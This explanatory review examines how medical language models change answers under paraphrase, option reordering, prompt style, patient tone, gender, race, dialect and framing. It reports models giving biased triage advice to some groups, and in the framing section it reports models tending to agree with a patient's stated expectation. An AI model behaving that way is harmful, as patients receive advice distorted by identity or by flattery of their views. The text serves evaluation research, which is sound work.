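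Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results for the new Epic model. They think a large effect is unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change after the model was introduced and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. The steady rates are only partly reassuring, because alerts could change which patients get cultures and antibiotics without changing how many do. The comparison between versions may also favour the new model, because staff received its alerts while the old model ran silently. Ideally, both models would have run silently, but the hospitals could not switch off alerts they relied on for patient care.

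## Rewording, answer order and layout in prompts to language models

A language model can give a different answer for the same patient, hospital and records if someone rewords the question, reorders the answer options or asks for a shorter explanation.

### Why equivalent prompts can produce different answers

The probabilities that a language model gives to the next token depend on all the text before it:

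P(next token | all the text so far)

If a multiple-choice question ends with "Answer:", the model in effect chooses the letter with the highest probability. Replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" changes the tokens the model receives, and therefore the calculation that produces those probabilities. Training usually makes the results similar, because the two terms appear in similar contexts, but the model's design doesn't guarantee that they will be equal.

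In the training text, different formats are also followed by different kinds of answer. An exam question is usually followed by an answer letter, a case report by a discussion, and a health forum post by informal advice. A prompt that looks like one of these makes the matching continuation more likely. Layout can matter for the same reason. Sclar and colleagues (2023) showed that changing only the formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, could substantially change a model's accuracy.

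Zheng and colleagues (2023) described a related problem in multiple-choice tests, where models tended to choose certain option letters regardless of the options' content. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model scores each option by adding a fixed bonus for its letter to the evidence for the diagnosis. The evidence is worth 1.0 for pneumonia and 0.6 for a blood clot in the lung, and whichever diagnosis is labelled A gets an extra 0.5.

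| Order of options | Score for pneumonia | Score for clot | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pneumonia, B: clot | 1.5 | 0.6 | Pneumonia (probability 71%) |
| A: clot, B: pneumonia | 1.0 | 1.1 | Clot (probability 52%) |

The order decides the answer here because the evidence separates the two diagnoses by only 0.4, less than the model's preference for the letter A. If the gap were 2, reordering the options would change the probabilities but not the answer. Reordering should therefore change answers most often on hard questions and in weaker models, where the model has no clear favourite.

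### Which edits leave the task unchanged

Researchers have tested many kinds of edit under the heading of prompt sensitivity, and some of them change more than the wording.

| Edit | Does the correct answer stay the same? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes, if the meaning is intact | Nothing clinical |
| New layout or order of options | Yes, though its letter may change | Nothing clinical |
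| Brand name in place of a generic drug name | Yes | The model must know that both names mean the same drug |
| Solved examples, or an instruction to reason | Yes | How the model reaches its answer |
| "None of the other answers" in place of the correct option | No | The model must reject every remaining option |
| A broader request | Not necessarily | What the user is asking for |

A changed answer after either of the first two edits is a clear prompt artifact, but a drop in accuracy after either of the last two may only mean that the task became harder or less specific. Solved examples and instructions to reason fall in between. Developers add them hoping to improve the model's answers, so a changed answer is a problem only if nobody can predict whether the edit will help.

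### Paraphrases and drug names

Alkaeed and colleagues ran the most careful paraphrase test. They checked whether each rewording preserved the meaning, which left 1,761 paraphrases of 200 questions, half from MedQA, which uses US medical licensing questions, and half from a set called DiagnosisQA. They tested 16 open models, which anyone can download, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, a rough measure of model size). The answer options and their order never changed. The researchers took each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters, so random sampling could not have caused any of the changes in the answers.

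On average, 7% to 17% of paraphrases changed the answer, depending on the model and question set. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one paraphrase changed the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If each of about nine paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, roughly 60% of questions would have had at least one change. The observed share is lower partly because it excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. But the rate of change also varied between questions about twice as much as it would if the changes were independent, so they seem to have clustered on certain questions, as the example with the two diagnoses would suggest. Most models also changed their answers more often on MedQA, where they were less accurate, than on DiagnosisQA.

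The 15% figure comes from one of the weakest models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 29% of the MedQA questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 20%. A model that gets most questions wrong in any wording has few correct answers that rewording could turn wrong. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical was the most accurate model on MedQA, at 72%, but it also had the highest share of questions that switched between right and wrong, at 37%.

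Recasting the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language changed the most answers, while expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice changed few. The main tests used compressed models, which need less memory but can be more sensitive to rewording. On DiagnosisQA, the compressed LLaMA3.1-8B changed its answer for 7% of paraphrases, compared with 3% at full precision. The difference was smaller for most other models, but results for the full version may not apply to a clinic that runs a compressed model on its own computers.

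Without such checks, a paraphrase test can change the meaning of the text. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used software to replace medical terms with close matches, and gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation". Auscultation is listening to the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument for doing it, so swapping the words may turn a sentence into nonsense. The paper's finding that models perform better with replaced words than with rearranged sentences is hard to interpret if some of the replacements changed the meaning.

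Drug names allow a cleaner swap, because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same medicine. Gallifant and colleagues (2024) exchanged the two in medical exam questions and found that accuracy generally fell. Part of the drop could come from missing knowledge, since rephrasing won't help a model that has never connected a brand with its generic name. The model could also have memorised the exam questions and recognise them less easily with a different drug name. In either case, a doctor using the model would not expect the choice of name to matter.

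### The order of the answer options

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the effect of option order on MedGemma-4B in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, using 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. They shuffled the options, shifted them all by one or two places, or swapped the positions of only the wrong options. On average, the model changed its answer to 59.1% of the questions. Swapping the wrong options lowered accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, while shifting all the options lowered it by up to 27.4 points.

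The larger figures are hard to believe. MedGemma-4B answered 47.6% of the questions correctly in their original order, so a loss of 27.4 points would leave it at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. In another of the paper's experiments, on 1,000 questions, its accuracy averaged 45.1% across four orders of the options, and its answers agreed 70% of the time. These results conflict, possibly because the scoring program failed to track where some options had moved and counted the correct diagnosis under its new letter as a changed answer. The 70% agreement is more plausible, and it still means that the order of the options affected many answers.

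Stronger models may be less sensitive to the order of answer options. Alkaeed cites an earlier study in which reordering the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2.8%. That figure doesn't show how many answers changed.

Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which also lowered accuracy. The new question is harder for anyone, so the drop is weaker evidence than is sometimes claimed that models recognise familiar answers instead of reasoning about the patient. In the original question, a model only had to judge the correct option better than the rest, but now it has to reject every other option. If it correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, independently, it will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³).

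The test is still relevant to medicine, since the right diagnosis may be missing from the list a doctor has in mind. But a drop in accuracy reflects both the difficulty of the questions and the model's reliance on familiar patterns. A fair test would compare the model's drop with that of doctors answering the same two versions.

### Solved examples and instructions to reason

Two common ways to improve a language model's answers are few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question, and chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that both made MedGemma-4B worse on the MedMCQA questions.

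| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 47.6% |
| Minimal prompt asking for the answer only | 43.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 41.9% |
| Three solved examples with reasoning | 40.8% |
| Three solved examples | 35.7% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, but it changed whether the model was right on 30% of the questions. It turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones. On one question about organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the condition and the antidote, atropine, then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

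Some of the loss may come from the limit on response length. The researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and counted a response with no readable answer as wrong. A response cut off before it stated an answer would be marked wrong even if it was heading for the right one. The experiment therefore shows only that step-by-step prompts hurt this model under this limit, not that reasoning hurts medical models in general.

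The effect of the solved examples is harder to explain away, because they show the model what an answer should look like, which should make its responses easier to read. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model copied irrelevant patterns from the examples, and report that its bias towards particular letters rose from 0.14 to 0.47. They define this bias as the average gap between how often the model chooses each letter and how often that letter is correct. By this definition, a model with 35.7% accuracy cannot score above 0.32, because its correct answers add equally to both frequencies. The 0.47 must therefore be wrong or come from a different formula, so the explanation is plausible but poorly supported.

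Limiting how much a model writes can have opposite effects on different models. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked four open models how urgently patients needed care, using 39 cases in two versions each (78 prompts). They then repeated the test with a prompt that allowed only two or three sentences of reasoning.

| Model | Original prompt | Two or three sentences |
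|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.0% | 29.5% |

Marimuthu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 depends on writing out long chains of reasoning, whereas Mistral's longer answers mostly add noise. The changes for Gemma and Qwen were only two or three cases out of 78 and could easily be chance, but the other two changes were 12 and 16 cases. A hospital that adopted the shorter prompt because it worked well with Mistral would have made DeepSeek-R1 considerably worse.

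Telling a model to answer as a practising physician has similarly unpredictable effects. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five small models on 600 exam and research questions in five prompt styles, including this roleplay. Roleplay lowered Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA from 44.5% with the original wording to 26.5%. On PubMedQA, where models answer a research question from an abstract, it raised Phi-3 Mini's accuracy from 42.5% to 47.5% and Llama 3.2's from 59.5% to 65.0%. Hariprasad concludes that roleplay consistently lowers accuracy and advises against using it in healthcare. The advice is reasonable for these models on exam questions, but the results don't support it as a general rule.

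Hariprasad's consistency score is the share of the five styles that produced the model's most common answer to a question, averaged over all questions. Phi-3 Mini scored 0.70 on MedQA, but it gave the same answer in all five styles to only 19.5% of the questions.

### Broad requests and checklists

Doctors rarely ask multiple-choice questions, and they may not spell out everything they want to know. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models with more and less specific requests. They used the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, at two Chinese hospitals. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, as well as small open models.

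Each model received a patient's record up to a particular decision, followed by one of three requests. The focused request named the task, such as determining the stage of the cancer. The broad request was to assess the patient's current situation and say what should happen next. The third was a checklist, which for staging required the extent of the tumour, the affected lymph nodes and any distant spread, with evidence for each, along with the overall stage and the staging system used. The record and the marking criteria stayed the same for all three.

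The main score, decision quality, ran from 0 to 100 and measured how well the response met the criteria for that patient. Each criterion carried equal weight. A response earned full marks for meeting a criterion, sometimes half marks for meeting part of it, no marks for leaving it out and a penalty for getting it wrong.

The broad request lowered the average decision score of all 30 models, by a median of 10.48 points. Some models ran at settings that allow random variation, but chance would have raised some averages and lowered others. The size of the effect varied by task. When the models had to plan a patient's initial tests, the broad request lowered the score in 88% of comparisons. In one such case, a model included a biopsy, a check for distant spread and routine blood tests when asked directly about tests, but left out all three when given the broad request. For diagnosis, where the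 record usually included a pathology report, 85% of scores did not change.

Zhang and colleagues describe these lower scores as less complete coverage, not necessarily wrong answers. A doctor who asks what should happen next may get a sensible reply about treatment that says little about staging, and that reply would lose marks under the criteria for the omission. The lower scores still show that these models often fail to work out for themselves what a particular stage of care requires, so they are not purely a prompt artifact. This failure matters if busy doctors ask short questions.

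The checklist raised the average decision score in 28 of the 30 models, but only by a median of 2.17 points. It also lowered faithfulness to the record, a separate score for avoiding invented or misquoted facts, in 28 models. In one example, the checklist covered the severity of side effects and any changes to treatment. The model added a useful grading of the patient's mouth sores, but it also diagnosed an inflammation of the oesophagus that nobody had confirmed and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that it was still under way. A list of headings seems to encourage a model to write something under each one, even when the record contains nothing relevant.

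The researchers also report that safety scores fell with the checklist, but only in 19 of the 30 models, which is not far from an even split. Their finding about faithfulness is more convincing, and Marimuthu and colleagues' results fit it. When Marimuthu's group limited Gemma 2 9B to two or three sentences, the share of its explanations without invented details rose from 43.6% to 74.4%, although its accuracy barely changed. Another small language model checked the explanations and could have missed some invented details, but a shorter explanation does have less room for them.

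### Whether size or medical training helps

Larger models were not reliably more stable, at least within the range that Alkaeed and colleagues tested. Several of the most stable models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but some models of that size flipped their answers more often than smaller ones. There is less evidence on much stronger models, and it is harder to compare. In the gender-swap experiment by Yang, Levy and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had a 14.1% flip rate for one-sentence paraphrases. That is within the range for the small models, but it includes random variation between runs and comes from different questions.

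Frontier models are clearly more accurate. In the cancer study, GPT-5.1 had the highest overall decision score with focused requests, at 85.6, and the lowest score in the group was 29.8. Yet every model lost points when the request became broad, so even with more capable models, users still need to ask specifically for what they want. Much less is known about how often the newest models change an answer after a simple, verified paraphrase.

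Medical training does not reliably help either. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven pairs of models, each a general model and a medical one of the same family and size, on two question sets. Only one of the 14 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in flip rate, and there the medical model, MedQwen2.5-7B, was less stable. At the usual 5% threshold, 14 comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%, if the comparisons were independent). Each set had only about 100 questions, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm from medical training.

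Medical training can improve a model's knowledge without making the model easier to use. Hariprasad tested Meditron-7B, which was trained on medical papers and guidelines but not to follow instructions. The PubMedQA prompts asked for a yes, no or maybe, but 99% of the model's responses contained no readable answer, so its score of 2% barely measures its medical knowledge.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

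Meditron's result is an extreme case of a more general problem. Many tests use a short program to find the answer in a model's response, for example by looking for the first standalone capital letter from A to D. Such a program would mark "The most likely diagnosis is pneumonia" wrong even if pneumonia was the correct option, because the sentence contains no such letter. It would record "A 72-year-old man with these symptoms..." as answer A. If a new wording changes only how the model phrases its reply, the diagnosis can therefore appear to have changed. Rigid matching like this accounted for much of the variation between prompts in *Flaw or Artifact?*.

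This explanation could apply to several of the medical results. Hariprasad cut off responses after 10 tokens, which left a model playing a physician little room for an introduction before its answer. Phi-3 Mini gave 105 unreadable responses on MedQA across the five styles, and it answered 36 fewer questions correctly with roleplay. If a third of the unreadable responses came from the roleplay prompts, they could account for nearly the whole drop.

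Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-4B's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8% when they ignored its written response and took the option letter with the highest probability. They also report a gain of 26.3 points for the larger MedGemma-27B, but they calculated it from scores on two different sets of questions, so it cannot measure the accuracy lost by relying on written answers.

Scoring does not explain every changed answer, however. Alkaeed and colleagues also scored answers by the probabilities of the letters, which leaves no written response to misread, and still found that 7% to 17% of paraphrases changed the answer. But this method makes a model choose a letter immediately. A model allowed to write a sentence first might give the same diagnosis for every wording, so these flip rates may not match what a user would see.

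The cancer study avoids both problems. Its models wrote full responses, and another language model judged whether each response met the criteria, accepting any wording with the same meaning. Three doctors checked a sample of 108 responses and agreed with that judge on 80% of the criteria and with each other on 84%. Rigid matching therefore cannot have caused the lower scores for broad requests, although those scores depend on the decision to apply the same criteria to all three requests.

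Whether unreadable answers should count as errors depends on how a hospital uses the model. A doctor reading the screen will understand "the most likely diagnosis is COPD" without a letter beside it. If other software reads the response and files it in the patient's record, a small change in format can lose the answer. In an example from Alkaeed, a model had to return its diagnosis in a field named "answer". After a change to the prompt's vocabulary, it still diagnosed COPD correctly but renamed the field "My answer is", and a program looking for the original name would have found nothing.

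## How patients write: tone, errors, framing and identity

Researchers wrote the rewordings and prompts described so far. Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms make typing mistakes, exaggerate or understate their symptoms, and reveal personal details. Some of these features have nothing to do with the illness, but others provide some evidence about it, so a model isn't always wrong to change its answer because of them.

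### When a changed answer is justified

| Feature of the message | What it could tell a doctor |
|---|---|
| Extra spaces, capital letters | Almost nothing |
| Typos | Usually nothing, though suddenly garbled writing can be a sign of a stroke |
| Hedged or dramatic language | Perhaps how bad the symptoms are, depending on how the patient usually writes |
| Sex | The risk of many diseases |
| Housing or income | Some risks, and whether the patient can easily come back if things get worse |
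| A hopeful or a sceptical question | What the patient expects, but not what clinical trials found |

Tone is the hardest of these to judge, because a model that gives different advice when a patient hedges may be using the evidence correctly. Suppose 10% of the patients who write about a symptom have a serious illness. Those who are seriously ill hedge ("maybe a bit of pain") in 20% of their messages, while patients with a minor complaint hedge in 40%. By Bayes' rule, a patient who hedges has a 5% risk of serious illness and a patient who doesn't has a 13% risk.

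A model receives the same text whether the patient or a researcher added the word "maybe". An experiment that inserts hedges into a finished message can therefore show that tone affects the answer, but not whether tone should affect it. To judge that, researchers need to know how real patients with and without serious illness write.

*BayesBench* (2026) includes a triage test in which a simulated patient reveals symptoms one message at a time in a particular style, such as an anxious patient who exaggerates them or a dismissive one who plays them down. The style is unrelated to how urgent the case is, but it distorts the reported symptoms, so a model has to infer the style and then adjust for it rather than just ignore tone. The models could do the first step, inferring the style from the messages.

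### Nine edits to patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in nine ways. They used 61 cancer cases, each pairing a summary written by GPT-4 with a patient's question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They used a language model for the edits that swapped or removed the patient's gender and those that made the tone uncertain or colourful. They made the other edits with simple text rules, such as altering 3% of the characters to create typos.

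Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) replied to each message in free text. Another language model then extracted answers to three questions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should receive a resource such as a laboratory test. Answers also varied when the same message was run repeatedly, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. The table shows the remaining rate, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

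| Edit | Answer changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
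| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so it can exceed the column before it.

The study's best-known figure, 7–9%, counts changes in either direction (the first column), although MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes it as an increase in advice to manage at home. The paper puts changes towards managing at home at about 5 points and wrong changes of that kind at about 4, but the nine edits in its table average slightly less (3.8 and 3.6). The net rise in advice to manage at home was probably smaller still, because some answers moved the other way, but the paper doesn't report it. Overall accuracy did not change, which suggests that the edits corrected about as many answers as they spoiled.

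Colourful language clearly had the largest effect. The evidence for an effect of gender is weaker. Swapping the patient's gender changed 7.8% of answers and adding typos changed 7.0%, so most of the 7.8% could come from making any edit at all. The gender swap moved more answers towards staying at home than typos did, but so did putting the message in lower case.

Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, so that the correct answer would not depend on gender, but this removed only the obvious cases. In one Reddit post printed in the paper, a 55-year-old woman asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke because of her heart flutters. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a standard score for that decision, has long counted female sex as a risk factor, so a different answer for a man might be correct.

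The researchers also tried to confirm their results at temperature 0, assuming that repeated runs of an unedited message would never differ. But their table shows a 24% rate of change for unedited messages, so this check can't support the main result.

### Whether women receive worse advice

After the extra-whitespace edit, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The 7% is probably a difference in percentage points, since the paper's charts plot one rate minus the other. MIT News presents the gap as a general result, but the paper gives it only as an example for that edit.

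Answers about whether to visit a clinic changed more often for women than for men, and more often changed wrongly to "no visit". Answers about whether to manage at home changed more often for men, but a larger share of women received wrong advice to manage at home.

These comparisons are between different people with different complaints, so they don't isolate the effect of gender. They also rest on only about 140 cases, divided between the sexes, because the researchers had clinicians' answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

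The researchers also removed all mention of gender, asked each model to guess it, and found gaps between the patients the model took for men and those it took for women. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time. GPT-4 may have based its guesses on the severity of the case, because it recommended urgent action for none of the cancer patients it took for women. If so, the gap reflects which cases the model labels female rather than worse treatment of women.

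The last experiment presented 1,333 exam-style cases in four forms: ordinary written cases, short conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, longer conversations, and summaries of the longer conversations. Every edit lowered diagnostic accuracy, by about 7 points on average. The average drop was 7.5 points for ordinary written cases and 7.6 for conversations with several turns, so conversation made almost no difference to the size of the drop, although the paper and MIT News both describe the problem as worse in conversation.

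### Doctors and models reading the same edits

Checking whether clinicians also change their answers is one way to judge whether a model's changed answer is reasonable. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 texts to four models and 36 medical students, with three students reading each text. They concluded that edits to gender and tone affected the models more than the students.

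That conclusion is doubtful because it relies on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the edited one. It can't be high for a reader who nearly always gives the same answer. A model that tells 2% of patients to manage at home can score at most 0.14 bits, even if it never changes its mind, while a reader who tells 40% to do so can score up to 0.97. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, so they would have scored low on those questions whether or not the edits changed their answers.

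The students changed their decisions more than the models did when a language model had summarized the case. With the summaries, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often. If the summaries left out important symptoms, the students had good reason to decide differently. *The MedPerturb Dataset* doesn't show whether the changes were justified, because it compares decisions without scoring them as right or wrong.

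*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the models' answers against physicians' readings. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 readings, and the majority of three readings of each original message counted as the correct answer. The edits to tone were gentler than in the 2025 study, usually adding a word or phrase such as "really" or "I think". On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Adding colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

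Some edits might have changed a message's meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the edit. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points.

| Reader | Manage at home | Visit | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
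| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

DeepSeek and Qwen changed many recommendations that physicians had no reason to change, whereas the losses for the other three models were modest. DeepSeek's first figure may be a misprint, since its three figures average −10.9 but the paper gives its overall average as −14.2. The physicians' row is weak evidence of how steady physicians are, because the researchers chose cases on which the physicians were steady.

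Two messages can get the same yes/no answers without being clinically equivalent, as noted in the paper. For example, a physician might recommend a visit for both patients but want the second seen sooner. The study also lacks a neutral paraphrase for comparison, so the losses could come from rewriting in general rather than from tone or gender.

The errors differ in direction from those in the 2025 study. Most of the newer models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. The two studies tested different models on different tasks. The 2025 models wrote a free reply to the patient, while the 2026 models answered yes or no. *The Medium is the Message* claims only that advice changes, not that it reliably changes in one direction. Claims that untidy or emotional messages lead chatbots to send patients home therefore go beyond the evidence.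 All five models in the newer study date from 2024 or 2025, so even that study doesn't show how the latest models behave.

### Positively and negatively framed questions

The wording of patients' questions also reveals the answer they expect. "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" should be answered from the same trial evidence, whatever the patient hopes. If a model's conclusion changes with the wording, that is therefore easier to call an error here than in triage.

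*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 6,614 pairs of positive and negative questions. Both questions in a pair came with the same trial abstracts, taken from a Cochrane review, which pools medical trials. Some pairs asked directly about effectiveness, safety or cost. Others mentioned an opinion, such as a friend or doctor saying the treatment would or wouldn't work.

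Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled each response by whether it presented the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment. Two responses agreed if they received the same label. For comparison, Yun and colleagues asked the positive question twice and measured how often the two responses agreed.

| Questions | Positive question asked twice | Positive and negative question | Difference |
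|---|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 points |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 points |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 points |
| Plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |

Framing lowered the odds of agreement by about 20%. The effect is real but modest, since most of the disagreement appeared even when the question was identical. Some of that baseline disagreement may come from the judge misreading responses. A pair of answers labeled "higher" and "uncertain" also counts as a disagreement, although a patient would hardly call them contradictory.

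The comparison is also incomplete because nobody asked the negative question twice. If questions such as "How ineffective is this treatment?" produce more variable answers, part of the 4.2 points comes from that variability rather than from a bias towards what the patient expects.

In the four-turn conversations, the patient kept pressing the same view and finally decided to take or avoid the treatment "as you recommended" or "as you discouraged it". The larger effect in these conversations is consistent with language models' known tendency to agree with users. Mentioning a doctor's opinion could reasonably change the advice given to an individual patient, but it can't change what the abstracts report, which is what the judge scored.

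Plain language made no significant difference to agreement or to the framing effect, although Yun and colleagues had expected it to strengthen that effect. They may have found no difference because they supplied the same abstracts each time, whereas a chatbot that searches with the patient's own words might find different studies. Simplifying can also lose information, as when "uterine carcinosarcoma", a rare and aggressive cancer, became "womb cancer".

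### Stated and inferred identity

Some patients mention facts about themselves that have little bearing on their complaint. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues (2025), who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description. The models more often directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

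According to the summary, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences. But homelessness could justify admitting a patient sooner, because someone with nowhere to live may be unable to rest or return for a check-up. The somewhat higher rate of mental illness among LGBTQIA+ people could hardly justify a sixfold difference among patients with the same symptoms. Income is not a medical reason to give someone a better scan.

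Such effects also appear in Chinese models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three of them and found that sex, ethnicity, income and insurance affected their output more than education did. Qwen, for instance, more often suggested transferring uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

A model may also react to an identity the user has not stated. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) inserted real conversations between people and chatbots ahead of yes/no questions about whether to seek care for a symptom. A doctor had confirmed that the right answers did not depend on who was asking. Llama 3 70B's answers to Black and White users differed significantly on just under half of the medical questions, and it advised Black users to seek care more often overall.

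The "just under half" figure is less alarming than it sounds. Kearney and colleagues picked the questions on which each model was least certain, and with 8,011 conversations even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The average differences in medical advice appear to be under 0.1 in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" by less than 2.5 percentage points. The earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style, so the models may have reacted to the topic.

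Dialect offers a cleaner test because a researcher can change a sentence's dialect without changing its content. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used a language model to translate prompts, such as "I have had tremors for a week", literally into African American Vernacular English. As its title states, the conclusion about bias depends on which cue researchers use to signal identity. A model could therefore pass a test that uses stated race but fail one that uses dialect.

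### Patients telling their own story

Patients' accounts differ from medical notes in many ways at once. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who describes symptoms through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the financially strained patient's and 53.1% with the other patient's. All twelve did worse with both patient voices, and the drop was no smaller for larger models.

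In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". The clinical version reads "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but when given the patient's wording, eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. The models seem to have treated the symptom the patient denied as one the patient had.

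Three physicians checked 100 of the cases and found no missing or altered facts. However, 79% to 94% of the patient versions, depending on which model checked them, added at least one clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. A new detail could justify a new answer, so Singh and colleagues tested whether the accuracy gap grew with the number of additions, and found that it didn't. In the 106 cases with the fewest differences, where both patient versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, the gap was still 6.5 points.

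This is good evidence that the models handle such accounts badly, but it doesn't show that vocabulary or dialect is the reason. The patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the model that wrote them used a higher temperature. The physicians also rated the patient versions as less realistic, so models might handle patients' real messages better or worse than these.

The script a patient types in can affect triage. Many people write Indian languages in the Latin alphabet on their phones. *Script Gap* (2025) compared triage of messages in native and Latin script. It describes a patient with stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery, which is an emergency. The model interpreted the message correctly in both scripts but triaged it differently, so better translation would not have solved the problem in this example. The difference was plainly an error,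 since the choice of alphabet has no bearing on whether a patient has an infection after surgery.

### Why the effects fall unevenly

A model can apply the same rule to every message and still give some groups worse advice. Suppose typos add 2 percentage points to the rate of wrong advice, whoever makes them. If 70% of messages from people writing in a second language contain typos, compared with 20% of other messages, typos raise the rate of wrong advice by 1.4 points for the first group and 0.4 points for everyone else.

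Patients' writing varies with education, age, native language and health. Yun and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy. Tremor, poor eyesight, pain and exhaustion make typing harder, so some of the patients who most need good advice may write the messages that models handle worst. The size of this disadvantage is unknown, because the triage studies simulated such patients by editing other people's messages.

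A model that uses tone sensibly for most patients can still harm some groups more than others. In the earlier example, hedging lowered the estimated risk of serious illness from 10% to 5%, because patients with minor complaints hedged more. Suppose that people in a second group hedge in 60% of their messages, however ill they are, because they were brought up to be polite to doctors. Their hedging is unrelated to how ill they are, so their risk stays at 10% when they hedge. A model that learned from the first group would still estimate 5%, half the actual risk, in most of their messages.

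## Irrelevant or conflicting text given alongside the case

Hospital software often adds text to prompts automatically. A system that reads chest X-rays may attach the reason for the examination, the report on the patient's previous X-ray and a draft note from another program. Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the patient's record or a medical library for passages that resemble the question and adds the closest matches to the prompt. Passages that resemble the question aren't always relevant to the case. For example, a search for "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) can return last year's report of an effusion that has since cleared.

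The same X-ray can reach a model with two earlier reports at one hospital, a one-line reason for the scan at another and no text at a third. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) warn in *MC-CXR* that the added text may be out of date, belong to another patient or contain errors from an automatic summary. A model should use relevant text and ignore irrelevant text. If a report on a sore knee changes its reading of a chest X-ray, the report is acting as a prompt artifact.

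### Chest X-rays paired with another patient's text

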